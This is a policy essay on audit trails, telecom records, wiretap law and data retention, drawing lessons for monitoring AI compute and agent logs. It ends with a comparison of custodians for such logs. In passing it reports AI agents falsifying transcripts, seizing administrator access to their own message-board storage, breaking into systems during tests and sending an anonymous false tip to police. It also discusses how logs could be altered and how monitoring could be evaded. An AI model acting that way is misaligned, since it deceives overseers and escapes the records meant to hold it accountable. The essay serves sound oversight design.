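On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour. Regulators took nearly five months to reconstruct this "flash crash". They had several partial records. Since the late 1980s they had been able to request trading data from brokers through "electronic blue sheets", and separate audit trails covered shares and options. Combining these records was slow and prone to error because they often had no identifier in common.

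The SEC proposed a single audit trail twenty days after the crash. Brokers and exchanges report to it what happens to each order, and a processor joins the reports by matching their identifiers. Here is an invented order to buy 500 shares:

| Event | Who reports it | Identifier on the report |
|---|---|---|
| Broker receives the order | Broker | A1 |
| Broker sends it to an exchange | Broker | A1, R7 |
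| Exchange receives it | Exchange | R7, X4 |
| 300 shares trade | Exchange | X4 |
| Broker cancels the other 200 | Exchange | X4 |

The processor finds R7 in reports from both firms, links them and gives the whole sequence one number. The SEC calls this a "daisy chain". If the broker failed to report that it had sent the order, the processor would find no match for the exchange's report. Times have to agree as well, so brokers must keep their clocks within 50 milliseconds of the national standard. The method is weaker at the start of the chain. If a broker took an order by telephone, ignored it and recorded nothing, no other firm would have a report of it.

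The system took far longer to build than planned. The SEC adopted the rule in 2012 and approved the exchanges' plan in 2016. The exchanges missed their first deadline in 2017 and in 2019 replaced their contractor with FINRA, the private body that supervises brokers. They declared the system complete in July 2024. SIFMA (2026), the brokers' trade association, puts the total at almost 14 years.

The Consolidated Audit Trail also costs far more to run than planned. In 2016 the SEC expected running costs of about $55.8 million a year, but the exchanges' first budget for 2025 was more than $248 million, about four and a half times as much. One cause was the volume of data. The plan allowed for about 14.6 trillion records a year, and the system received 154 trillion in 2024, more than ten times as many. At those figures, the cost per million records was about $1.60, compared with about $3.80 in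 the original forecasts.

Anyone budgeting for AI activity logs could easily make the same mistake. The number of agents and the amount of text each one produces are both growing quickly, so the records would grow quickly too under a scheme that logged every action. To cut costs, the SEC in March 2026 let the exchanges delete data more than three years old, relax processing deadlines and cap spending, according to RegAlert's *SEC Approves Amendment to NMS Plan to Further Reduce Costs* (2026). The 2026 budget is about $156 million, still nearly three times the original estimate.

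### Disputes over names and money

The original plan would have let regulators identify the investor behind each order. Critics objected that one database would hold the personal details and trades of nearly every American investor. The SEC gave way in stages. In 2020 it let the exchanges omit social security numbers, dates of birth and account numbers. In February 2025 it also let them omit the names, addresses and birth years of Americans, and in January 2026 it let them remove such details from past records.

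Regulators can still follow suspicious trading across markets, but to learn who was behind it they must ask the brokers, often through the electronic blue sheets that the new system was partly meant to replace. SIFMA would prefer a secure central system for these requests. An AI monitoring scheme could also keep records of conduct separate from customers' names, leaving the names with the company until an investigator has a reason to ask for them. Because the company could lose or withhold the names, this approach works best when the company also has a firm duty to keep them.

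The exchanges own the system, and they and the brokers have fought over who should pay for it. A 2023 funding plan allowed the exchanges to pass their share on to brokers. A federal appeals court struck it down in July 2025, mainly because the SEC had not properly justified that provision, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model*. The interim plan that the SEC approved in March 2026 divides the system's cost for each trade equally among the exchange, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker. Opponents challenged it in the same court within days. In a separate case in Texas, investors dispute the SEC's authority to require the database at all. In February the judge agreed to keep that case on hold until mid-July.

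On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to end the arrangement. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) reports that the agency would take over the database from 29 exchanges and associations and pay for it with money from Congress. Brokers and exchanges would report directly to the SEC. SIFMA supports the change, which would free its members from the fees. The public can comment until 25 January 2027, and the present system continues in the meantime.

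There is little evidence that the database has reduced market abuse. In April 2026 the SEC was still asking the public about its effectiveness and cost. The database has been complete for little more than two years and now gives regulators their only view of orders across all markets, so it would be unfair to call it a failure. But its history gives little reason to expect that a country could achieve similar coverage of AI within two or three years.

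### Money and compute as things to audit

Financial auditors use a unit that everyone accepts. A dollar is worth the same in every department's accounts, whereas the number of H100-equivalents in Alder's data centre depends on a disputed conversion. Auditors also work with double-entry bookkeeping, which records each transaction twice. When Alder pays $10 million for chips, its accounts show $10 million less in cash and $10 million more in equipment. The seller also records the sale, and the bank records the payment.

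Those outside records are often the auditor's best evidence, provided they come directly from the source. Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in 2020 when €1.9 billion that it claimed to hold in Asian banks turned out not to exist. For years, its auditor had accepted documents from a trustee instead of asking the bank directly. An auditor checking Alder's rented chips should likewise get the bills from the cloud company, not from Alder.

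Outsiders hold few records that could be matched against Alder's for the chips it owns. Customers could in principle confirm about a fifth of its GPU-hours, although their records would be in tokens rather than chip-hours. The capability research, nearly two-thirds of the total, happened entirely within Alder. The electricity supplier could confirm that the chips were busy, but no outsider has a record of what they were used for.

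Compute also leaves less evidence behind than money does. An auditor who doubts a shop's sales figures can count the goods on its shelves and work backwards to what it sold. Once a GPU-hour has passed, there is nothing left to count, and the model a training run produces does not reliably show how many GPU-hours went into it. Alder can also copy the model and keep the original, so counting its models would not reveal that a copy had gone elsewhere.

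Financial records can also be mislabelled or disputed. WorldCom put false labels on real dollars, and accountants argue constantly about what counts as an investment or what a brand is worth. Shared rules have made these problems manageable. *One Year Later* (O'Reilly, 2025) describes how, after the crash of 1929, accountants standardised practices that businesses already used, and the law then required companies to report in a standard form. O'Reilly's AI Disclosures Project hoped to do the same for AI but "didn't get very far initially", because it struggled to find a standard language for so new a technology. It did find that companies already collect detailed logs for their own use, which suggests that AI has many of the records it needs but few shared standards for reporting them.

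Auditors' ways of expressing doubt would transfer more easily. They can give a clean opinion, a qualified one noting a specific problem, an adverse one rejecting the accounts, or a disclaimer saying they could not get enough evidence to judge. If Alder refused to let its auditor see a rented site, the auditor could qualify its opinion. If Alder had no usable logs, the auditor should issue a disclaimer.

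Financial auditors also disregard errors too small to affect a reader's decisions. A common rule of thumb sets the threshold at 5 per cent of profit, which is close to Dean and Larsen's 6 per cent error but measured against a different base. In 1999 the SEC's staff warned companies not to rely on the rule alone, because a smaller error can matter if it turns a loss into a profit or hides a breach of a regulation. A small error could matter for the same reason if Alder reported 14 per cent under a 15 per cent cap.

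An ordinary audit cannot guarantee that a company has not deceived its auditor. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for AI, and an auditor could rule out significant deception only at the highest. They consider the top two levels infeasible with present methods and recommend the second-lowest for the leading companies in the near term. At that level auditors see more of a company's confidential information and rely less on its statements, which is roughly what financial auditors already expect.

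### Records made at the time

In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, the accountant Jim Germer (2026) responds to the FRONTIER Act, a bill that would give licensed private verifiers access to a developer's records at any time. He calls the bill a meaningful step forward, but argues that oversight begins too late without truly independent verification and records made when the events happen.

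The differences between money and compute strengthen his argument. A financial auditor who arrives late can still count the stock and write to the bank, but a compute auditor has fewer ways to reconstruct what happened, so a right of access is of little use if the company kept no log. Even a day's delay can matter, as METR found with OpenAI's copy of the message board.

Both of Germer's conditions are needed because a record made at the time can still be false. Some of OpenAI's agents falsified transcripts, and WorldCom entered false figures quarter by quarter.

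Rule 17a-4 is the easiest of the three institutions to adapt to AI monitoring. Each firm keeps its own records, so no national database is needed, and the SEC can penalise a firm for missing records without first proving what they contained. An AI version would also have to require companies to send hashes of their logs to an outside party at regular intervals.

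## What telephone and internet records show

Telephone companies began keeping records of calls so they could bill for them, whereas stockbrokers keep their messages because a rule requires it. The police later found the call records useful, and governments have since imposed requirements of their own. The United States made carriers build wiretapping capability into their networks, and the European Union made them store records of everybody's calls and internet use.

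Laws on telephone and internet communications usually distinguish content (what people say or write) from metadata (facts about a communication, such as who called whom, when and for how long). The US Supreme Court gave the content of calls constitutional protection in 1967 but refused in 1979 to protect the numbers a person dials (Hurwitz 2017, *EncryptionCongress Mod (Apple + CALEA)*).

### Call records and the bills between carriers

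A phone carrier's switch (the machine that connects calls) writes a call detail record for each call. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Law Enforcement and Technology* (2025), the record can include both phone numbers, the length of the call, whether it was completed and which cell towers it used. The record doesn't include what was said. Investigators can get these records with a subpoena or court order if the carrier still has them.

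Suppose customers of one carrier, Birch, call customers of another, Cedar. Birch records each call so that it can bill its customers. Cedar also records each call because Birch owes it a fee for completing it. At the end of the month, Cedar bills Birch for 10.2 million minutes, but Birch's records show only 10 million.

Carriers usually agree in advance to ignore small differences, perhaps up to 1 per cent. The difference here is 2 per cent, so Birch and Cedar exchange their detailed records and match them by number and start time. The unmatched entries may have an ordinary explanation, such as a file that Cedar processed twice or calls that ran past midnight on the last day of the month. Contracts often let each carrier audit the other's billing records. Carriers also make test calls of known length and check that they appear correctly on the bill.

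An auditor could test Alder in the same way, by buying 300 requests through ordinary customer accounts and later looking for them in Alder's log. If the log omitted 1 per cent of customers' requests at random, the auditor would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 300 missing. The test would be cheap and wouldn't expose anyone else's messages. But it couldn't show whether Alder logs its own research, because outsiders can't submit that work.

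Matching carriers' records is better at finding missing minutes than false labels. US carriers used to pay one another more for long-distance calls than for local ones. Some calls arrived with the caller's number missing or altered, so the receiving carrier couldn't tell which fee applied. The industry called these calls "phantom traffic", and in 2011 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, ordered carriers to pass the caller's number along.

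A carrier's records of its customers' calls are fairly reliable because the carrier gains nothing by misreporting that one suspect called another. Phantom traffic suggests that carriers' records are less reliable when they affect the carriers' own costs. An AI company accounting for its own chips has the same conflict of interest, so its records need more outside checking than a phone company's records of its customers.

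Business records cost investigators little because the company has already paid to make them, but the company may keep them only for as long as it needs them. A customer on a flat monthly plan doesn't need an itemised bill, and internet providers often exchange traffic without charging one another. Europol and Eurojust, the EU agencies for police and judicial cooperation, warn that providers routinely delete traffic data before investigators ask for them, according to *Towards new EU data retention rules* (González Vidal and Mildebrath, 2026). AI companies have a stronger reason to keep measuring use, because every answer uses chip time even if the customer pays a flat fee. But they need only the token counts for this and can delete the text.

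### CALEA and the duty to make networks tappable

The old telephone network was easy to tap because each call had its own electrical circuit, and an investigator could attach a recorder to the wire. Tapping became harder when digital switches mixed many calls together and features such as call forwarding could send a call somewhere other than the number dialled. The FBI told Congress of 183 recent cases in which digital switching had interfered with a lawful wiretap, though critics questioned its statistics.

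Congress responded in 1994 with the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA). A carrier's equipment must be able to isolate one customer's communications, identify the numbers involved, and deliver both in a standard format to investigators outside the carrier's premises. It must do this without disturbing the service, exposing more than the court order allows, or revealing the surveillance. Hurwitz says CALEA was arguably the first time Congress made private firms design their technology to help the police.

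To carry out a wiretap, investigators need legal authority separate from CALEA, normally a court order, and an employee of the carrier must help switch on the tap. The government may not dictate the design of the equipment. Carriers that follow the industry's own standards are presumed to comply with CALEA. Failure to comply can bring a penalty of $10,000 a day.

The government and the carriers shared the cost. Congress authorised $500 million to adapt equipment installed by the start of 1995. Carriers generally had to pay to make newer equipment comply, unless the FCC found that compliance was not reasonably achievable. A similar split might suit AI data centres, where adding taps to an existing building could cost far more than including them in a new one.

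CALEA covered telephone companies but left out "information services", such as websites and email. The FCC later extended it to some broadband and internet telephone providers. Many messaging apps are still not covered, so a suspect can switch to a service that has no duties under the law. A monitoring law that covered only companies training large models could have the same weakness if others did similar work with models they had bought or copied.

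An early draft of CALEA would have restricted carriers' use of encryption. Congress dropped the restriction because it and the FBI believed the government had already solved the encryption problem with the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that gave the government a copy of each key. Researchers then found serious flaws in the chip, and it never came into general use. Because Congress had dropped the restriction, CALEA requires a carrier to decrypt a message only if the carrier provided the encryption and has what it needs to undo it.

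This exception has become important. US judges authorised 2,101 wiretaps in criminal cases in 2023. Investigators encountered encryption in 472 of them and could not decrypt the messages in 425, about a fifth of all authorised wiretaps, according to the Congressional Research Service.

### Salt Typhoon

In October 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group tied to the Chinese government, had broken into several US broadband providers. At the time, Schneier on Security's *China Possibly Hacking US “Lawful Access” Backdoor* said only that the hackers "might have accessed" the providers' wiretap systems, possibly through a company that handles wiretap requests for them.

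The FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, confirmed some of this in a joint statement on 13 November 2024. The hackers had stolen customers' call records and intercepted the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics. They had also copied some information subject to court-ordered requests from law enforcement. In August 2025 the United States and its allies published an advisory that described hackers entering networks through known flaws in routers. The agencies did not say in either document that the hackers had entered through the wiretap systems.

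Some experts blame CALEA more directly. Matt Blaze, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, told Congress that the law had made the attack possible (The Washington Times, 2025). Susan Landau, a cybersecurity professor at Tufts University, argues that the hackers exploited weaknesses that stem directly from the law (JED, *Cybersecurity expert warns of government vulnerabilities following Salt Typhoon attack*, 2025). Schneier on Security's *Arguing Against CALEA* quotes Blaze's more general argument that the wiretap requirements have hardly changed in three decades, while networks have changed radically and now give eavesdroppers many more ways in.

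The official findings support Blaze's general argument better than the claim that CALEA caused the breach. Carriers would have had call records to steal even without CALEA. But the law probably made the break-in more valuable to the intruders, because a wiretap system contains information about whom the government is watching. A foreign intelligence service could use this information to learn which of its spies the FBI had discovered.

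An earlier case in Greece is clearer evidence that intruders can use a phone company's own wiretap function. In 2004 and 2005, unknown intruders planted software in Vodafone Greece's switches, activated the built-in wiretap function and copied calls from about 100 phones, including the prime minister's. Vodafone had not installed the separate program that would have let its staff manage the taps.

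Hackers steal ordinary business records too. AT&T disclosed in July 2024 that hackers had copied about six months of call and text records for nearly all its mobile customers from a cloud storage account. A monitoring scheme for Alder should therefore avoid collecting readable data in one place, whatever the legal reason for collecting it. In Cankaya's design the verifier holds only hashes, so hackers who broke into its systems would learn little. They would learn more by breaking into the sealed facility or stealing a list of customers under investigation.

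The law should also require the holder to protect the data. In January 2025 the FCC ruled that CALEA requires carriers to secure their networks against unlawful interception, but it withdrew the ruling that November.

### Compulsory retention in Europe

Under CALEA, a carrier has to be ready to tap a particular person when an order arrives. The EU's Data Retention Directive of 2006 instead required providers to keep data on every customer in advance. According to Agence Europe's *Most Member States want new EU legislative framework*, they had to keep data showing the source, destination, time, duration and type of each communication, and the location of mobile phones, for six months to two years. The directive did not cover the content of communications.

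The Court of Justice of the European Union annulled the directive on 8 April 2014 in *Digital Rights Ireland*. It held that storing the data of practically everyone, without any link to a crime, was a disproportionate intrusion on privacy. The court treats storing data and looking at them as separate intrusions, as Berthélémy and Lund (2026) explain in *Advocate General rolls out the red carpet for Commission’s mass data retention*. A law that requires companies to store too much is therefore unlawful even if it has strict rules on access.

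Later rulings have allowed some retention. The conditions depend on how much the data reveal and how serious the purpose is:

| Data | When a law may require providers to keep them for everyone |
|---|---|
| Traffic and location data | During a genuine threat to national security |
| IP addresses (numbers that identify an internet connection) | To fight serious crime, for a limited time; to fight any crime, if providers keep the addresses strictly apart from other data |
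| Customers' names and other identity details | To fight any crime |

To fight serious crime, a law may also require providers to keep traffic and location data for particular people, places or periods. Governments have stretched these limits. *Renewed debate on a future EU data retention framework* (Mildebrath and González Vidal, 2026) reports that the French authorities have affirmed a threat to national security continuously since 1994, so the exception for such threats has in effect become permanent. Belgium limits retention by area, but Berthélémy and Lund, who campaign for digital rights, say its criteria cover almost the whole country.

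The court may soon loosen the rules. On 3 September 2026 one of its legal advisers, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, proposed letting countries require general retention of traffic and location data if providers kept the different categories in "genuinely watertight separation", so that nobody could combine them into a picture of a person's private life. He still found that several of the Belgian rules in the case broke EU law, partly because they let providers decide which data to keep. His opinion does not bind the judges, who have yet to rule, according to the Court of Justice of the EU's *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026).

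Strict separation would make some checks on AI companies harder. An auditor who compares Alder's token counts with its agents' activity logs has to combine two sets of records. Alder could label both with the same random number and keep customers' names elsewhere, but under a strict reading of Szpunar's test even that might count as combined use.

The European Commission is considering a new data retention law. It planned to finish assessing the options by March 2026 and suggested that a proposal could follow by the end of June. By July it had not published the assessment, and the law's prospects had become less certain because at least one influential member state had reservations. Most member states favour keeping data for about a year. Germany's government has proposed a narrower national law under which internet providers would store IP addresses for three months.

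### Whether retention helped investigators

After two decades of argument, there is still little good evidence on whether data retention helps to solve or prevent crime. A 2020 study for the Commission found that police forces could not provide reliable figures on how often retained data had been decisive, though interviews suggested that it had helped indirectly in some cases. Mildebrath and González Vidal also describe a 2026 academic study that compared crime in 11 member states between 2000 and 2019. Crime fell, but only a year or more after countries introduced retention. The fall seemed to come from deterrence, because people believed the state was watching, rather than from more arrests and prosecutions. One study of 11 countries can't settle the question, especially since countries that adopt retention may change their policing in other ways at the same time.

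Neither supporters nor critics could measure the benefit of the data, partly because nobody required police forces to record how they had used it. A law on AI records could avoid this by requiring investigators to report how often they asked for logs, how old the logs were and whether using them changed the outcome.

The evidence on how long to keep records is somewhat better. Figures that governments gave the Commission around 2011 showed that about 70 per cent of the data investigators requested were no more than three months old when first requested, and about 90 per cent were no more than six months old. These figures partly reflect how long providers kept data, because investigators cannot usefully ask for deleted data. In the 2020 study, police most often asked for data up to a year old in countries with compulsory retention, but only three to six months old in countries without it.

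Six months may be too short a time to keep AI logs. A telephone investigation often starts with a known crime, but an AI incident can stay hidden until someone reads the log. Anthropic's January break-in stayed hidden this way for more than half a year.

Privacy groups prefer a "quick freeze", an order issued once there is a suspicion, which requires a company to preserve the data it already holds. Several countries without general retention rely on such orders. In Ireland an ordinary one lasts 90 days, and in Austria 12 months. A freeze would have worked for the Hugging Face attack, because an order could have required OpenAI to preserve the message board as soon as it knew that its agents were responsible. It would not have helped with Anthropic's break-in, which nobody suspected at the time.

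### Where AI traffic differs

An AI company takes part in its users' conversations, while a telephone company carries conversations between other people and doesn't need to understand them. Encryption may protect a question on its way to Alder, but Alder's model normally needs the unencrypted text to answer it. Encryption therefore blocks investigators less often than it does in telephone cases, and any duty to keep records could cover far more private text.

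The line between content and metadata is also harder to draw. The length of a phone call reveals little about what the callers discussed, but an AI agent's activity log might show that it searched a medical database, opened a file called "divorce" and emailed a lawyer. Those entries describe actions, so a law could class them as metadata, yet they reveal nearly as much as the conversation. Microsoft researchers showed in 2025 that even when a chatbot's traffic is encrypted, the size and timing of the packets in its answer can reveal the topic.

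Rules for AI records should therefore depend on what each field reveals. Token counts, chip-hours and model names reveal little about a customer, and Alder could keep them for years. File names, web addresses and search terms need nearly the same protection as the text itself.

A law that made Alder keep every customer's conversations would go further than the 2006 directive, which the court annulled even though it didn't cover the content of communications. Requiring Alder to keep the logs of its own agents and tests would intrude much less, because most of that text comes from machines and employees at work. Such a rule would also have covered Anthropic's break-ins and the attack on Hugging Face, which all began in the companies' own tests. But it would not help investigators trace a customer who used Alder's model to commit a crime.

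## Who would hold the records

If the law made Alder keep logs of its agents and tests, someone would still have to decide who stores them. It could be Alder, the cloud company that rents it chips, a private verifier or a government agency. A fifth option is split custody, in which Alder keeps the data and an outsider keeps only hashes of it, called commitments, that would expose a later change.

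Four tests help to compare these custodians: knowledge (whether their records show enough to settle a dispute), independence (whether they gain from a particular outcome), security (how well they can keep intruders out), and survival (whether the records outlast a custodian that goes bankrupt or loses its funding).

| Custodian | Knowledge | Independence | Security | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
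| AI company | Most complete | None | No extra copy to steal | Poor |
| Cloud provider | Chips, hours and traffic, but not purpose | Fair; none if it is the same firm | Good against ordinary criminals | Good at a large provider |
| Private verifier | Whatever it copies | Depends on who pays | Hard for a small organisation | Poor without a named successor |
| Government agency | Whatever companies send | Good, unless the agency is involved | One attractive target | Good, unless a new government ends the scheme |
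| Split custody | As complete as the company's log | Good against changes, poor against withholding | Outsider holds nothing readable | Hashes survive, data may not |

Suppose an AI agent broke into a hospital's booking system at 02:10 on 3 March and copied 5,000 appointments. The hospital discovers this in June and traces the agent to a machine that a company called Alder rents from a cloud company, Elm. Alder blames a customer, but the hospital suspects one of Alder's own security tests. Who is right depends on which account started the agent, which is recorded in one field of Alder's log.

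### If Alder keeps the log

Alder's staff could change the account name before anyone asked for the log. An agent might also change it, since OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to the system that stored their message board. Alder could refuse to hand over the log, or might already have deleted it in May under its normal schedule. Hackers could steal it, as they have stolen research from at least two leading AI companies, according to Brundage and colleagues. But Alder has the data anyway, so leaving the log there doesn't give hackers another target.

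If Alder went bankrupt, its logs would be among the assets for sale. The sale of user data became an issue when the owner of Character.AI, an app for chatting with invented characters, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. The US Trustee, the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcies, asked the court for an ombudsman to advise on which user data the company could sell. The company replied that its privacy policy already allowed the transfer. The judge encouraged it to consider an ombudsman but did not require one, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026).

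Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that Character.ai's draft sale contract included none of the nine conditions that 39 states and Washington, D.C. had set for user data. On 24 November, 42 attorneys general asked the court to reject the sale. They said it would include chat histories from more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, along with IP addresses and the risk scores the company had given to flagged users. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026) reports that they also quoted the company's promise not to sell personal information.

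A new investment vehicle called Smirks and Pangs won Character.ai at auction with a bid of over $32 million, according to the company's statement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). That is about $1.50 per US account, even if the brand, the app and the models were worth nothing. The deal covers 21 million user accounts along with the platform and its models, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The sale still needs approval from a Delaware court, which has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December, according to Faisal's *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (2026).

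So records can survive a bankruptcy but pass to an owner whom neither users nor investigators chose. Deleting the minors' chats would protect their privacy but could destroy evidence for lawsuits alleging that the company's chatbots pushed children to suicide and self-harm.

Alder's test logs contain fewer private conversations, but a rival might want to train its models on them. A retention law could require any buyer to take over the duty to keep the logs and forbid the buyer to use them for anything else.

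### What a cloud provider knows

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, proposed that cloud companies act as intermediaries between AI companies and regulators. Banks already play a similar role, since they must check who their customers are and keep records that can expose money laundering. Cloud companies would keep records of chip use, check customers' claims and, in some cases, cut off a customer that broke the rules. They already collect much of what they would need:

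| Record | What it shows | Could the customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Names, payment details, login addresses | Much of it |
| Billing | Type and number of chips, hours used | Very difficult or impossible |
| Cluster | Power use, traffic between machines | Partly, by disguising the work, probably at a cost in speed |
| Single machine (only some providers collect this) | How busy the chips and their memory are | Partly, in the same way |
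| Workload | Code, data and settings | The provider normally cannot see these |

Elm's billing records would show that Alder had the machine at 02:10. Elm also meters data leaving its clusters, so it might have a record of a transfer to the hospital's address. Alder could not alter either record. But Elm cannot see which account started the agent, so its records would confirm where the attack came from but not who was responsible. Elm might also have deleted the traffic data by June if it no longer needed them for billing. If Elm's records leaked, they would reveal information about Alder's business but not the text of any conversations.

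Providers can sometimes infer the purpose of a job from its pattern of activity. Programs trained on records of more than 3,000 jobs identified AI work with 95 per cent accuracy, but Heim and colleagues warn that a 5 per cent error rate may be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. According to Ansari's hardware taxonomy, nobody had systematically tested such programs against customers who disguise their work.

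Each provider also sees only its own part of a customer's work. Suppose a rule covers training runs above 10^26 operations, and Alder does 40 per cent of such a run at Elm before moving the model to another provider. Neither provider sees a total above the limit. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to record the rate of computing as well as the total. A rate high enough to reach the limit in 90 days would give Elm a reason to ask questions, even if Alder left after 36 days.

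The chips themselves also keep records. Nvidia's H100 has counters for operations, memory use and traffic between chips, but engineers designed them to find faults, and anyone who controls the chip's firmware can access them. Ansari considers them the weakest form of on-chip metering against a dishonest operator. Tamper-resistant counters would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become common enough.

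Providers could record individual requests to models as well. Ansari's later taxonomy, which covers models in use, notes that these requests are far more numerous than training runs and reveal more about users. A company can also misstate which model answered a request. *Compute Monitoring*, an article in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, warns that a government could go further and order providers to open customers' data. Elm would then know much more about the break-in, but it would have to give up the confidentiality it promises its customers.

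Large providers protect their systems better than most of their customers could. Heim and colleagues judge this protection sufficient against most opportunistic attackers if customers do their part, but almost certainly inadequate against state-backed hackers.

### When the provider and the AI company are the same firm

If Alder owned the data centre, it would also hold the billing records, and the hospital would lose its independent evidence about the machine. Google, for example, builds data centres for its own AI. Other companies have close financial ties to their providers. Heim and colleagues cite OpenAI's ties with Microsoft and Anthropic's with Amazon, and see "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting" in such cases because both sides profit from fast progress.

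They would apply the same rules to a company's internal use of chips as to a customer's use. They also suggest spot checks, a register of chip sales, protection for whistleblowers, licences for providers and rules to keep providers independent of their AI customers. These measures would make lying riskier, but most would not create a second record of what happened on 3 March. The firm that connects Alder's building to the internet might have a second record, at least of the traffic to the hospital.

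### A private verifier

Brundage and colleagues describe the records that private auditors would see at each of their four levels of assurance. They call the cost estimates very uncertain.

| Level | Length | Records available | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | A few internal documents about one system | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months | Compute allocation records, samples of training and test logs | $1 million or more |
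| 3, high | Several years | Detailed logs and compute accounts with cryptographic proof of origin | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs from all infrastructure, surprise inspections | Several million dollars a year |

At level 2, an auditor that copied one test session in a hundred would have a 1 per cent chance of holding the session from 3 March. At level 3, the auditor would have continuous access, so it could probably have copied the log before anyone knew of the dispute. Alder could not alter that copy, but the auditor could lose it, leak it, or keep quiet about it for fear of losing a client.

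To prevent leaks, Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work on the company's premises or on monitored devices. But if the auditor takes no copy away, it doesn't hold the records, and the hospital would still depend on Alder's own files. A contract could let the auditor keep hashes of everything it read, which would at least expose later changes.

How to pay auditors is a familiar problem, because a client that chooses its auditor can also replace it. From level 3 upwards, Brundage and colleagues require the auditor's funding to come from someone other than the audited company. It could come from insurers, an industry levy, a fund run by a regulator, or large business customers. They don't recommend any of these options yet because there is little evidence on how well each one works.

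They focus particularly on insurers because an insurer wants to know the true risk before it sets a price. After an incident, however, an insurer that covers Alder's liability would save money if the log indicated that a customer was at fault. Insurers may therefore be better suited to fund routine audits than investigations of disputed incidents.

Other safeguards would restrict the auditors. Lead auditors would own no shares in the company, and staff would have to wait before moving from an auditor to an AI company or the reverse. Auditors would also limit the share of their income that comes from any one client. Other professions often set this limit at 10 or 15 per cent, which is hard to meet in an industry with so few leading companies. An auditor with five equal clients gets 20 per cent of its income from each, and would need at least seven to stay below 15 per cent. Brundage and colleagues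 accept that AI may need a higher limit.

Specialist AI auditors are small. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues estimated that METR had roughly 21 to 50 staff and that Apollo Research, another testing group, had 15 to 20. A group that small would struggle to protect several companies' logs from a foreign intelligence service. It could also close when a grant ended, so its contracts should name a successor to take over the records.

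### A government agency

If Alder sent its logs to an agency every day, it could not later alter or withhold the entry for 3 March. But the agency could lose or leak the log, and a store of every AI company's logs would attract spies, as wiretap systems have. The agency would know only what companies sent it, and staff who had never worked with Alder's software might need Alder's help to understand the entries.

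Agencies are independent of AI companies but can be parties to a dispute themselves. The UK's AI Security Institute was running the security tests in which Claude Mythos 5 affected real organisations. If the hospital's intruder had come from a government test, the agency would have its own reason to withhold the log.

An agency is unlikely to go bankrupt, but a new government can cancel its work. In the US, a new president revoked the 2023 executive order on AI after 15 months. The order had required companies to report the location and computing power of clusters above 10^20 operations a second, which is almost exactly the capacity of Alder's 100,000 H100-equivalents.

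### Data escrow

In data escrow, a neutral party stores records and releases them only under conditions agreed in advance. Software buyers have long used this arrangement. The maker deposits its source code with an escrow agent, and the buyer receives the code if the maker goes out of business.

Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) propose escrow for AI agents, drawing on an August workshop with 25 people from universities, AI labs, regulators and industry. The person or company responsible for an agent would register it with a third-party registry and receive an identifier for it. As with a car's number plate, a stranger could see that the agent was registered but would have to ask the registry who was responsible for it. The registry would also hold a profile of the agent, including its models and permissions. Sensitive details could go to an escrow holder, who would disclose them only through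 due process of law after the agent had caused harm. Hadfield and colleagues say the system needs no new law and could start with voluntary adoption.

If the hospital's intruder had shown such an identifier, a court could have ordered the release of the responsible party's name. Someone would have had to register that name before the break-in, so Alder could not have chosen it to suit the dispute. But an agent that is breaking in has little reason to identify itself. Claude left the name field blank when it sent its false tip to the Philadelphia police. The proposal suits agents that need something from another party, such as a bank account or rented chips, because that party can refuse to deal with an unregistered agent.

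Escrow could also cover activity logs. Alder might deposit an encrypted copy of its log every day and divide the key into three parts, any two of which would open the file. Alder, a verifier and a court officer could each hold one part. If each holder had a 5 per cent chance of losing its part, and the losses were independent, the chance of losing two or more would be about 0.7 per cent. A thief would need the file and two parts of the key. Alder could not block a release on its own, and the log would survive Alder's bankruptcy if the contract kept it out of Alder's assets and someone had paid for storage in advance.

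An escrow holder that cannot read a file cannot tell a real log from random numbers. The verifier and the court officer would therefore need to open a few randomly chosen deposits, long before any dispute, to check that they contained usable logs.

### Split custody

Under split custody, Alder would keep the only readable log and send outsiders a hash of each hour's entries. A common type of hash is 32 bytes long, so a year of hourly hashes takes about 280 kilobytes. Alder could send copies to a verifier, an agency and a university at almost no cost. To rewrite an hour's entries unnoticed, it would have to persuade all three to replace their copies of that hour's hash. Cankaya's scheme needs far more space only because it hashes each package of network traffic separately.

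With one hash an hour, Alder would have to show the investigator the whole hour's log to check the entry for 02:10. A hash tree avoids this by combining the hashes of single entries in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on until one hash is left. If the hour had a million entries, Alder could prove that one of them belonged to the log by showing that entry and about 20 hashes.

In the hospital's case, Alder could not change the account name in June without being detected, because the log would no longer match the hash that outsiders had received in March. The outsiders would hold only the hash, so they could not leak the log's contents. But Alder could still withhold the log or lose it. A court could treat a missing log as evidence against Alder, which would give Alder a strong reason to keep it. That incentive would disappear if Alder went bankrupt. A buyer might then delete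 the logs to save storage costs, and the outsiders would have nothing to check against their hashes.

Escrow would fill this gap, but a second copy of everything would be expensive and would give hackers another target. A reasonable compromise would be to hash all of Alder's logs and put encrypted copies in escrow only for the logs of its own tests and of its agents with internet access. Those copies would cover the kinds of activity behind the 2026 break-ins.

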